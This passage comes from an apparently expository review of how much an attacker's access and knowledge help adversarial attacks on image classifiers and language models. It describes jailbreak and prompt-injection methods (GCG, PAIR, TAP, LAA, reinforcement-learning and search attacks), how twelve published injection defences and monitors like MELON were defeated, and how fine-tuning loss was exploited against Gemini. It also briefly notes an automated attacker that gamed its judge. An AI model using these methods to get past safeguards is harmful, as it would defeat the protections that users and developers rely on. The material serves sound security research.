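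The gap was sometimes wider when the budget limited the total length of the change. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network for handwritten digits only against changes limited at each pixel. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with a total length limit of 2.5, PGD reduced accuracy to 69.2% from one starting point and 36.0% from a hundred. A single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

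Evaluators treat such a reversal as a warning because an attacker who has the weights also has the scores, and so should do at least as well. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, since averages can hide the problem. There should be very few images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient attack fails, and those are where to look for the fault. Other warning signs are a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, accuracy that rises with the budget, and an unlimited attack that doesn't always succeed. The ballot network showed the last two.

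The absence of a reversal is weaker evidence than a reversal. Randomised defences can also defeat gradient-free attacks. On one such defence that Croce and Hein tested, the gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy at 78.6%, while the gradient-based APGD lowered it to 48.8%. Tramèr and colleagues point out that transfer attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robustness, because they often succeed less than half the time.

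*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used the same check on models that classify an input by its similarity to training examples. The gradient-free attack, SPSA, was weaker than the gradient-based PGD on all but one type of model, which the paper therefore describes as masking its gradients. Most of the SPSA attacks estimated each gradient from only 16 random samples, so SPSA's weaker results on the other models are only weak evidence that those models don't mask theirs.

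*Keep It Real* (2025) tested filters that compress an image and rebuild it before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, failed in the same way as earlier defences. It held up well against attacks using gradients calculated through the filter, but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA. A second filter, designed to rebuild more realistic images, did better. Attacks using its true gradients were the strongest or nearly so, as expected. An approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, but only at a large budget of 16/255.

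### Five causes of a reversal

A poor attack loss, masked gradients and too little computation are all faults in how the attacker uses the weights. The table gives one example of each, with the model's accuracy under attack. Logit pairing, the defence in the last row, trains a network to give similar raw scores to different images.

| Cause | Defence | First gradient attack | Attack without the weights | Repaired gradient attack |
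|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor attack loss | CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues | 89.5% | 35.8% (Square Attack) | 0.0% |
| Masked gradients | Thermometer encoding | 80% | 67% (transfer) | 30% |
| Too little computation | Logit pairing, digits | 62.4% | 6.1% (Square Attack) | 4.1% |

In each case, the full-access attack was no longer the weaker one once someone had repaired it. The repair for logit pairing was to run PGD from 10,000 starting points instead of one, which takes so much computation that few developers would try it.

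Overfitting to a surrogate mainly affects attackers who lack the target's weights. They may know its training data and architecture and still do worse than an attacker who can query it. A better surrogate narrows the gap but may not close it, because the answers to queries contain information about the target that the surrogate lacks. Attackers with full access can overfit in a similar way. In the random resizing defence's own tests, the attack used the model's weights but was fitted to a few fixed sizes and borders, and it failed on new ones. This problem disappeared when the attack used fresh random draws of sizes and borders.

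A better algorithm alone may not help an attacker who doesn't know that the target has a defence. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found that defended models' gradients resembled those of other defended models more than those of undefended ones, even when the architectures were very different. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence is therefore likely to choose a surrogate whose gradients are a poor guide to the target's.

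### Whether any reversal survives

In some tests, full access still gave a slightly weaker attack. On eight of the nine models for handwritten digits in Croce and Hein's tests, the black-box Square Attack beat the white-box APGD with DLR by between 0.6 and 5.6 percentage points, and on the ninth both reduced accuracy to zero. More computation reverses at least one of these results. Against Mądry and colleagues' network, the best published white-box attack left 88.13% accuracy, slightly less than the 88.25% Andriushchenko and colleagues got with 50 runs of Square Attack. On a network trained with TRADES, however, Square Attack left 92.58% and the best white-box attack known at the time left 93.33%.

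These are differences between search methods, and an attacker with the weights can also use Square Attack, as AutoAttack does. Tramèr and colleagues recommend black-box methods to attackers with full access when the loss is hard to differentiate. None of the re-tests described here showed that having the weights left an attacker worse off if they used every available method.

An attacker who has the weights of only part of a system may remain at a disadvantage to one who has no weights but can test the whole system. Mahmood and colleagues printed their altered ballots, scanned them and passed the scans through a filter that removes printing noise. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, a small convolutional network misread every altered blank bubble in digital form and none after printing and scanning. The attack used the network's weights but did not account for the printer, the scanner or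 the filter. Someone without the weights might well do better if they could scan trial ballots and read the results, which would reflect the whole system.

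## Experiments on language models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone attacking an image classifier can make a pixel slightly brighter, but an attacker who changes text has to swap whole tokens, because a token can't be changed slightly.

Most of the research concerns two kinds of evasion attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, so that the model will follow them instead of the user's. Researchers usually limit the length of the added text instead of using a perturbation budget.

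### Searching over words

An attacker with the weights can measure how close the model is to giving a wanted answer. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote attack algorithms, gives the usual attack loss:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(t_i \mid c(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the text the attacker adds, often a short suffix, and $c(x)$ is everything the model reads, including $x$. The tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ are the answer the attacker wants, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives each one after the tokens before it. The attacker tries to lower the loss, which is $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ if the answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Developers use the same loss function, cross-entropy, to train language models on ordinary text.

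A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can take $10^{100}$ forms, so the attacker needs some guidance. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, gets it from the weights:

1. Calculate how fast the loss would change if each position in the suffix held a little more of each possible token.
2. Use these slopes to list the swaps that look most promising.
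3. Run the model on many of those swaps and keep the one with the lowest loss.
4. Repeat.

If $g_{i,v}$ is the slope for token $v$ at position $i$, the predicted effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is

$$\Delta L \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

This treats the loss as a straight line, which is reasonable for a small step but not for a jump from one word to another. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to pick candidate swaps, and has to test them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG takes 500 steps with 512 trials each to find a 20-token suffix. That is 256,000 trials, whereas Mądry and colleagues' standard attack on CIFAR-10 took seven gradient steps.

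A low loss doesn't guarantee success either. The wanted tokens are often just the opening of a compliant answer, and the model may go on to refuse. Researchers usually have another language model judge the full answer, but that model makes mistakes. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found that one benchmark's judge checked only whether an answer contained a certain number. It scored a model as fooled when the model had mentioned the number while warning the user about the planted instruction. It also missed a fooled model that gave the number in words. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, partly because one automated attacker had learned to raise its score by repeating the wanted phrase many times.

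### What the attacker can see

Attackers may have the weights, the probabilities of output tokens, or only the text. The table shows how the search works in each case.

| Access | Example | How the attacker improves the input |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GCG | The gradient suggests token swaps, and the attacker tests them |
| Token probabilities | LAA | The attacker changes tokens at random and keeps changes that make the wanted opening more likely |
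| Text only | PAIR, TAP | A second language model rewrites the request, reads the answer and tries again |
| Text only | People | A person does the same |

Some of the researchers who developed the Square Attack also developed LAA, which works on a similar principle. PAIR and TAP reword the whole request, so they produce ordinary sentences, while GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish.

An attacker with less access to a model doesn't necessarily need more queries. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites results in which PAIR found jailbreaks in fewer than 20 queries and TAP succeeded up to 94% of the time on GPT-4o with 30 queries. Both methods use a language model to propose rewrites, and that model has already learned a great deal about how people phrase things and what might persuade a reader, whereas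 GCG gets all its information about language from the target's gradient.

The usual labels are even less helpful for language models than for image models. Nasr and colleagues call an attacker who sees token probabilities "black-box", Labunets and colleagues call the same attacker "grey-box", and Wu and colleagues use "white-box". Labunets and colleagues report that some services return the probabilities of all tokens, OpenAI returns the top 20 and others return none, and that vendors have cut back on this information to hinder attacks.

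An attacker with access to the weights can also edit the model's parameters or internal activations, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes. These methods change the model instead of its input, so they aren't evasion attacks, but they mean that someone with a private copy of a model may not need a jailbreak prompt.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers, choosing the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence.

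The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed an input, received the target's answer and a score, and tried again, up to five times per session. After 32 sessions on each example, training adjusted the attacking model's weights to favour the kinds of input that had scored well. In the search attack, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote the most promising past attempts, using up to 800 queries to the target. The human attack was an online contest with more than 500 participants and \$20,000 in prizes.

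The defences fall into four groups. Some add a reminder of the model's real task to the prompt. Others train the model on known attacks, filter its inputs with a separate detector, or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks. Results for the search attack are for systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

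| Defence | Type | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | prompt | search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | prompt | search | 95% |
| RPO | prompt | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | prompt | gradients | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | training | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | training | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | training | search | 96% |
| Protect AI | filter | search | 90% |
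| PromptGuard | filter | search | 94% |
| PIGuard | filter | search | 71% |
| Model Armor | filter | search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | hidden check | reinforcement learning | over 80% |
| MELON | hidden check | search | 89% |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's. That accuracy was about as high with the defence as without it. The benchmarks also differ, so the defences can't be ranked from the table.

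The attacks' success depended heavily on the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no added defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would raise these rates. A fixed, ready-made attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini in these tests, so a developer who had tried only that attack would have thought the model was safe.

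RPO is the only defence on which the study compares an attack that used the weights with one that did not. The reinforcement-learning attacker had no weights, but its score included the probability of the wanted text, and it had also read the methods section of the paper describing the defence. A difference of two points between rates this close to 100% is weak evidence of which attack is better. The result does suggest that token probabilities were enough against this defence for an attacker who searched well. An attacker with the weights could also run this attack.

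Nasr and colleagues say gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable, because a small change of wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. They generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. But they tried gradients on only one defence, where the attack nearly always worked, so their judgement is based on wider experience rather than their own results.

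Token probabilities guided the reinforcement learning, but Nasr and colleagues found that they did not help the evolutionary search on tasks where the target model uses software tools. For those tasks, they gave the rewriting model the target's written output and scores out of ten from a third language model.

Only the test of MELON varied what the attacker knew while keeping the search the same. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. It raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions, on the assumption that the instructions came from the material the model was reading. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how MELON worked. When the attacker had the paper and the implementation, it quickly learned to write injections that had different effects in the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

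Knowing the defence gained the attacker 19 percentage points. In Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum's game with image classifiers, disclosure gained the attacker about one point at most. The attacker in that game already knew which defences were possible and could guess sensibly. An attacker who has never heard of MELON has no reason to suspect a second run, and so learns much more from disclosure.

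### People against automated search

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The participants had less information than most of the automated attackers. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions, but the organisers hid the models' names and didn't say which defences might be in place.

Up to 500 people may have tried a scenario that the search tried only once. If luck alone decided whether a search succeeded, two independent runs would have reached a combined success rate of about 90%. Some scenarios are probably hard for every run, so the real figure would be lower. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Individual attempts usually failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded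 on any of the six models tested.

The best person did slightly better than the search, and the crowd did far better. The crowd's advantage came from having many people with different ideas, each free to drop an approach that wasn't working. It can't have come from knowing more about the targets.

### Better search with the same weights

Some of the weakness of gradient attacks comes from their algorithms. In *Claudini*, AI agents had a library of more than 30 published attacks and a program for scoring new ones. They repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new algorithms. Every algorithm used the same model weights, loss, suffix length and amount of computation, so any difference in the results came from how the algorithms searched.

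The agents developed their best general algorithms on three small models, where the goal was to make the models produce random tokens. The researchers then tried these algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Nasr and colleagues call MetaSecAlign. The attack had to make the model output one particular word instead of following the user's instructions. The best earlier algorithm, with automatically tuned settings, succeeded 82% of the time, and the agents' best succeeded on all 50 test cases. In a separate experiment, agent-written algorithms also outperformed earlier ones against an open safety filter from OpenAI.

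The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing methods, and the study reports few new ideas. Anyone with the weights could therefore have gained those 18 points some time earlier. This also means that an experiment with 2025 algorithms may understate how much the weights help an attacker.

Nasr and colleagues' search had reached a 96% success rate on the same model without the weights, with a median of 37 queries per successful attack. Its task was different, to make the model misuse software tools, so the two rates don't show which kind of access is better for an attacker. But together they show that good algorithms can break this defence with or without the weights.

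### Loss values from a fine-tuning service

A company that hides its model's token probabilities may still reveal them through fine-tuning. Several vendors let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, and report the loss during training. Labunets and colleagues realised that if the training hardly changes the model, the reported loss shows roughly how likely the original model was to give the answer an attacker wants. They tested this on Google's Gemini models, whose weights are secret.

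Google's service shuffled the examples, so the researchers first had to work out which loss belonged to which input. They then used the losses to choose the text placed around 40 existing prompt injections. For comparison, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses:

| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
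| Search guided by the reported loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

This is one of the few experiments on language models that measure the effect of the attacker's information separately from the effect of search. Search alone added 18.8 points on the first model and 16.3 on the second, and the leaked losses added another 20.7 and 21.5.

Even the attacker with random numbers had some information, however. Labunets and colleagues tested the candidate from each of 45 rounds on the target and counted the best result for each injection, whereas the original injection had no alternatives to choose from. Part of the gain in the middle row therefore comes from trying many versions and keeping the best, which requires only text answers. Both searches had this advantage, so comparing them gives a more reliable estimate of how much the losses helped.

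The losses were less useful when the injections were used on a different model. Injections made for Gemini 1.5 Flash worked more than 80% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, but those made with random numbers instead of losses worked about as well. Labunets and colleagues suggest that the newer model was better at following instructions, including planted ones.

Google also ran a test with internal access and 15 million queries, but its attack succeeded only 0% to 9% of the time. Google was looking for a single text that would work across many inputs, which is much harder than attacking each input separately. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that better access hurt the attacker.

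Labunets and colleagues told Google about the leak in November 2024. In April 2025, Google stopped customers from making very small training changes and required at least four examples per batch, so that nobody could match a loss to a single input. These limits also hinder honest customers, who use the same settings and reports to train their models well.

### Access levels compared on the same models

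Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested one attack from each access level on the same seven open models. PAIR used only text, LAA used token probabilities, and AutoDAN had the weights. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the attacks differ in much more than that. PAIR has a language model rewrite the request, LAA searches for tokens, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to vary prompts that people wrote.

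AutoDAN doesn't use gradients either. *One Leak Away* (2025) explains that AutoDAN uses loss values to guide a genetic search. An attacker who could see the probabilities of the target tokens could calculate the same loss, so this "white-box" attack uses little or no information that a "grey-box" attacker lacks.

Park and colleagues set out to study the effect of the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation to give the model a role or a style. They prepared each attack against a model without a system prompt, then sent the same attack to the model after giving it one of five personalities unrelated to safety. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful.

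One personality raised LAA's success on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%, but added only 4 points to PAIR's success on the same model and nothing to AutoDAN's. On Llama 3.1 8B, changing the personality cut AutoDAN's success from 54% to as little as 2%. A change that most researchers wouldn't think to report could therefore alter the order of results in a comparison of access levels.

Attackers may also differ in whether they know the system prompt. Park and colleagues' attackers did not account for it. An attacker who knew the prompt could presumably prepare the attack with it in place, but the experiment doesn't measure how much that would help.

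A proper test would run the same search algorithm with the text, then the probabilities, then the gradient, allowing the same number of trials each time. The random-number experiment on Gemini comes closest, but it didn't test an attack with access to the weights. Also, all seven models Park and colleagues used date from 2024 or earlier.

### From open models to closed ones

GCG became well known for transfer attacks on commercial models. Suffixes made on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1, according to the original results cited in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026).

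Those models date from 2023, and later papers report less impressive results. *Adversarial Reframing* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, describes transfer between different architectures as weak. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) made GCG suffixes on pairs of open models that accept both text and images, then tried them as text on 14 other models. Success ranged from 0% to 100% for a single suffix, and tended to be higher when the target was built on the same language model as one of the models used to make the suffix.

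Transfer can also help the defender. Cai and colleagues sent jailbreak prompts made for large models to much smaller ones. The small models' answers helped a filter identify dangerous prompts and block them before the large model ran.

### Images and other continuous inputs

Many language models also accept images, and because images are a continuous input, an attacker can use the gradient as they would against an image classifier. This makes the weights extremely useful. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). With the weights, they could always find an image that jailbroke the model they attacked, for many kinds of request, in fewer than 500 gradient steps. Finding an image that worked on eight models at once took no longer.

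If these images were made on another model, without the target's weights, they hardly ever affected the target, even when the two models shared the component that processes images or the one that processes language. Using ensembles of eight surrogates didn't help either, which is surprising because ensembles work well against image classifiers.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier cases, using models that had started from identical weights but had been trained on different amounts of additional data. An image made on the first model raised the score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the others, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. An image made on an ensemble of eight close relatives of the target brought the score near the maximum, except when the target had gone through an extra stage of training. An attacker would rarely have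 eight such relatives of a commercial model.

Gupta and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing the input that models share from the internal representations that each develops for itself. Suppose a network turns an input into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and multiplies them by weights $w$. A second network computes exactly the same answers but has its internal numbers rotated by a random matrix $Q$. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. A change to the internal numbers does not. If the attacker makes the best change for the first network, the share of the damage that carries over to the second is

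$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. This is the same cosine that measures how good a surrogate is for a linear target. For a random rotation, its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, or roughly 1% when $H$ is 4,096, and half the time it has the wrong sign.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues tested the idea with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that the attacker feeds into the model in place of tokens. Soft prompts made on one language model had almost no effect on independently developed models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model, each fine-tuned on different data. The internal representations of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models. An attacker who knows which public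 model a company started from may therefore have a very good surrogate. *One Leak Away* treats this attacker as a separate case, between those who know nothing about the target and those who can query it.

The other similarity measure, CKA, was less informative. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions, but it was also 0.99 for some pairs of unrelated models. This agrees with Klause and Bunzel's finding that CKA didn't predict transfer between image classifiers.

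In the models that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked, a connecting layer translates image features into the language model's internal numbers. Gupta and colleagues argue that each model learns its own translation, so an image acts more like a change to the internal numbers than like text. When they attacked this layer's output directly, the attacks transferred to other models.

Later work had more success. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) made a single image using one surrogate model and tested it on other open models and on three commercial ones, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. On models it was not made for, the image succeeded much more often on average than earlier gradient attacks did. To keep it from depending on fine details that affect only the surrogate, they randomly moved, rotated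 and resized the image during the attack and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

They also changed the attack loss. Schaeffer and colleagues had tried to make the surrogate produce exact sentences. Cui and colleagues rewarded any answer with a similar meaning:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1 - \cos(\mu_t, e_t)\big)$$

Language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Here $\mu_t$ is the average embedding of the tokens the surrogate might produce next, weighted by their probabilities, and $e_t$ is a weighted average of the embeddings of the wanted tokens from that point on. The loss is low when $\mu_t$ and $e_t$ point in the same direction, even if the words differ.

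These attackers knew no more about their targets than Schaeffer and colleagues' attackers did, and used one surrogate instead of eight. Cui and colleagues say the earlier attacks failed because they overfit to the surrogate. The three commercial models were small or old versions, so the attack may not work as well on the strongest models.

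## Evidence from deployed systems and from practitioners

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided what the attacker knew. Someone attacking a commercial product has to gather this information themselves, and may never learn which model the product uses or why an attempt failed.

### Transfer attacks on commercial image services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu without knowing anything about the models behind them. They built surrogate models using about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. They varied the surrogates' architecture, depth and training, and used nine attack algorithms, for a total of 180 combinations. They used each combination to alter the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial examples to send to the services.

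Scoring the answers was difficult because each service returns several labels from its own vocabulary. A service may label a photograph of a baseball "sports", which isn't a mistake. Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand and ignored labels with low confidence. They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained. They also counted how often the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate, which can happen even when the service also returns the correct label.

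| Service | Misclassified, average of all attacks | Surrogate's wrong label returned | Misclassified, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The first two columns are averages for ResNet surrogates, so they describe an attacker who picks the other settings at random. The averages are low partly because several of the nine algorithms search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and such changes rarely transfer.

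The last column comes from an attack that uses no gradients. Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate. This beat many of the gradient attacks with the same limit per pixel value. But the change is large, about 25/255 if the values run from 0 to 1, and every pixel changes by the full amount.

The total length of the change correlated with the misclassification rate at more than 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for the largest change to any one value. This makes it hard to compare algorithms that make changes of different lengths. The one-step attack caused about 7 percentage points more errors than PGD. Mao and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer worse when they use more information about the surrogate, but the one-step attack also tends to make longer changes, which could explain much of the difference.

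Several laboratory findings did not carry over to the services:

- An earlier study had found that surrogates from the VGG family transferred well and others hardly transferred outside their own family. Here no architecture was consistently best.
- Starting from a surrogate already trained on all of ImageNet made it more accurate, but lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points. It raised the rate at which the services returned the surrogate's wrong label by 2 points. A single measure of similarity between surrogate and target can't easily explain both.
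- Simpler surrogates were not reliably better. VGG-16 caused about 8 points more errors than either the shallower VGG-11 and VGG-13 or the deeper VGG-19.
- Making the surrogate more confident in its wrong answer, as measured by the gap between raw scores, often didn't help. The gap between probabilities was a better guide to success.

Demontis and colleagues simplified their surrogates mainly by regularising them more strongly rather than by removing layers, so the third result doesn't really contradict theirs. One of the four depths may also have done best because of quirks in that particular network.

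Differences between the services accounted for about 64% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the choice of algorithm for another 24%. The surrogate's training accounted for about 1%, and its depth for almost nothing. An attacker therefore gained little by choosing carefully among these surrogates. The experiment can't show how much the services' own training data or architecture would have helped, since nobody outside the companies had them.

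Later tests also found commercial systems vulnerable. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) included Google's service in a comparison of 23 transfer attacks, and criticized earlier studies for rarely comparing similar attacks under fair settings. Liu and colleagues' ensembles did far better against the chatbots of 2024 than Mao and colleagues' single surrogates did against image services, though chatbots are a different kind of target. Amazon says its service keeps learning from new data, so the 2022 figures describe models the companies have probably replaced.

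### Knowledge that products gave away

Some attackers have learned much more about a commercial model than its owner intended. The best-documented cases come from security researchers, and several are in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques and case studies.

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used machine learning to detect malicious programs. In 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber studied the product's engine and model and found that the product strongly favoured a popular video game. SC Media, a security news site, attributes this to an exception Cylance's programmers made for the game, perhaps to stop false alarms. When the researchers added text from the game to malicious files, the product rated most of them harmless.

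Skylight Cyber's researchers needed only one fact about how Cylance's malware detector worked, and no gradient, to fool it. The analysis, the attack and the blog post took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The attack worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a sample of 384. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, gives the success rate as about 85% and says that Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Either rate is high for an attack that doesn't require rewriting the malicious program. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the attack still worked on the home edition that September, seven weeks after publication.

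Proofpoint's email filter accidentally gave attackers access to its scores by writing them into the headers of the messages it checked, where recipients could read them. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent it many emails, collected the scores and trained a surrogate model on them. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the official record of the flaw, says that an attacker could use such a surrogate model to write emails that get better scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

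Apple put a model called NeuralHash on its customers' devices, where anyone with enough skill could copy it. NeuralHash turns a picture into a 96-bit string called a hash, which should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture. In 2021 Apple proposed using it to find known images of child sexual abuse in people's iCloud photos. iClarified, an Apple news site, reports that a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found the model already hidden in the iPhone's software, exported it and rebuilt the whole algorithm.

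Another user then produced two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the version of NeuralHash it would use for detection, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, argued that the collision was unsurprising and changed little. Apple later withdrew the proposal but left NeuralHash on its devices.

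In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted NeuralHash again from a newer iPhone and used it only to calculate hashes, ignoring its internal workings. With an ideal hash of $n$ bits, the first match between unrelated pictures should come after about $2^{n/2}$ pictures, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures. For NeuralHash's 96 bits, that is $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion. With photographs of faces, the researchers found several matches after only $2^{16}$, or 65,536. For faces, NeuralHash therefore did about as well as an ideal 32-bit hash. Apple told them it had reproduced all their results.

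The hashes alone are enough to find these accidental matches, which show that the model was unreliable, but they don't let anyone choose which pictures will match. Earlier researchers, who had the model's weights, could alter a chosen picture so that its hash matched that of another.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes three other cases from ATLAS. The face-recognition company Clearview AI left source code and passwords on a badly configured server, and an attacker could have used them to download its models. Kaspersky's researchers attacked the company's own malware detector. They assumed that the user's computer would calculate each file's features and send them to the service. An attacker would therefore know the features and could train a surrogate on the labels that came back, much as Papernot and colleagues had done with hosted models.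 Starting in 2018, two fraudsters in China used a modified phone that bypassed the camera to feed artificial videos of other people's faces into a face-recognition system for tax accounts. They could apparently try as often as they liked.

Of the attackers in these cases, only the fraudsters were criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes this complaint about "real-world" cases generally, pointing out that researchers carried out many of them without malice and that it is often unclear who else would want to. Researchers also have reasons to publish clever attacks, which criminals would have reasons to hide. The cases are good evidence of how knowledge of a model leaks from products, but not of how often attackers use it.

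### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly guess. They searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They then looked at a commercial detector that recognises phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. During July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues went through screenshots of about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, sometimes several on the same page. For example, they changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. Phishers have used some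 of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

This is direct evidence that simple tricks are common, but the search could easily have missed gradient attacks. A successful gradient attack would make the detector confident that the page was safe, so the page would never reach the analysts. The researchers also picked out suspicious pages by eye, and the changes in a typical gradient attack are too small to see. They acknowledge that nobody can be sure how an attacker made a page without asking the attacker. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in their talk slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

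Their argument also rests on how companies use models. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defences. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual activity. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response next time. The spammer therefore has much less than label-only access, and the first layer would block most of the query attacks described earlier.

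Expertise can also replace gradients and queries. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, which returned scores. Four teams succeeded on every page and detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners had planned to copy the detectors by querying them, but when they saw how few queries the leaders had used, they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead.

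The query counts don't measure human effort. The two winners made their last submission after 42 days, while the person who came third had finished in 12. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see what the other teams would do, but ranking by time would still give a different order. The fourth team probably automated its search, so its 9,982 queries may have taken the least work.

Criminals have the same reasons to save effort. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part for an attacker is building a tool that makes many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not calculating an adversarial example.

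Similar arguments appear in work on network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in a network's traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both judge gradient attacks impractical against these detectors. The second paper notes that outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and that it isn't designed to answer their queries. The detector's features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. However, both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues on what real attackers do, so they add arguments but no new observations.

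### The case for assuming a well-informed attacker

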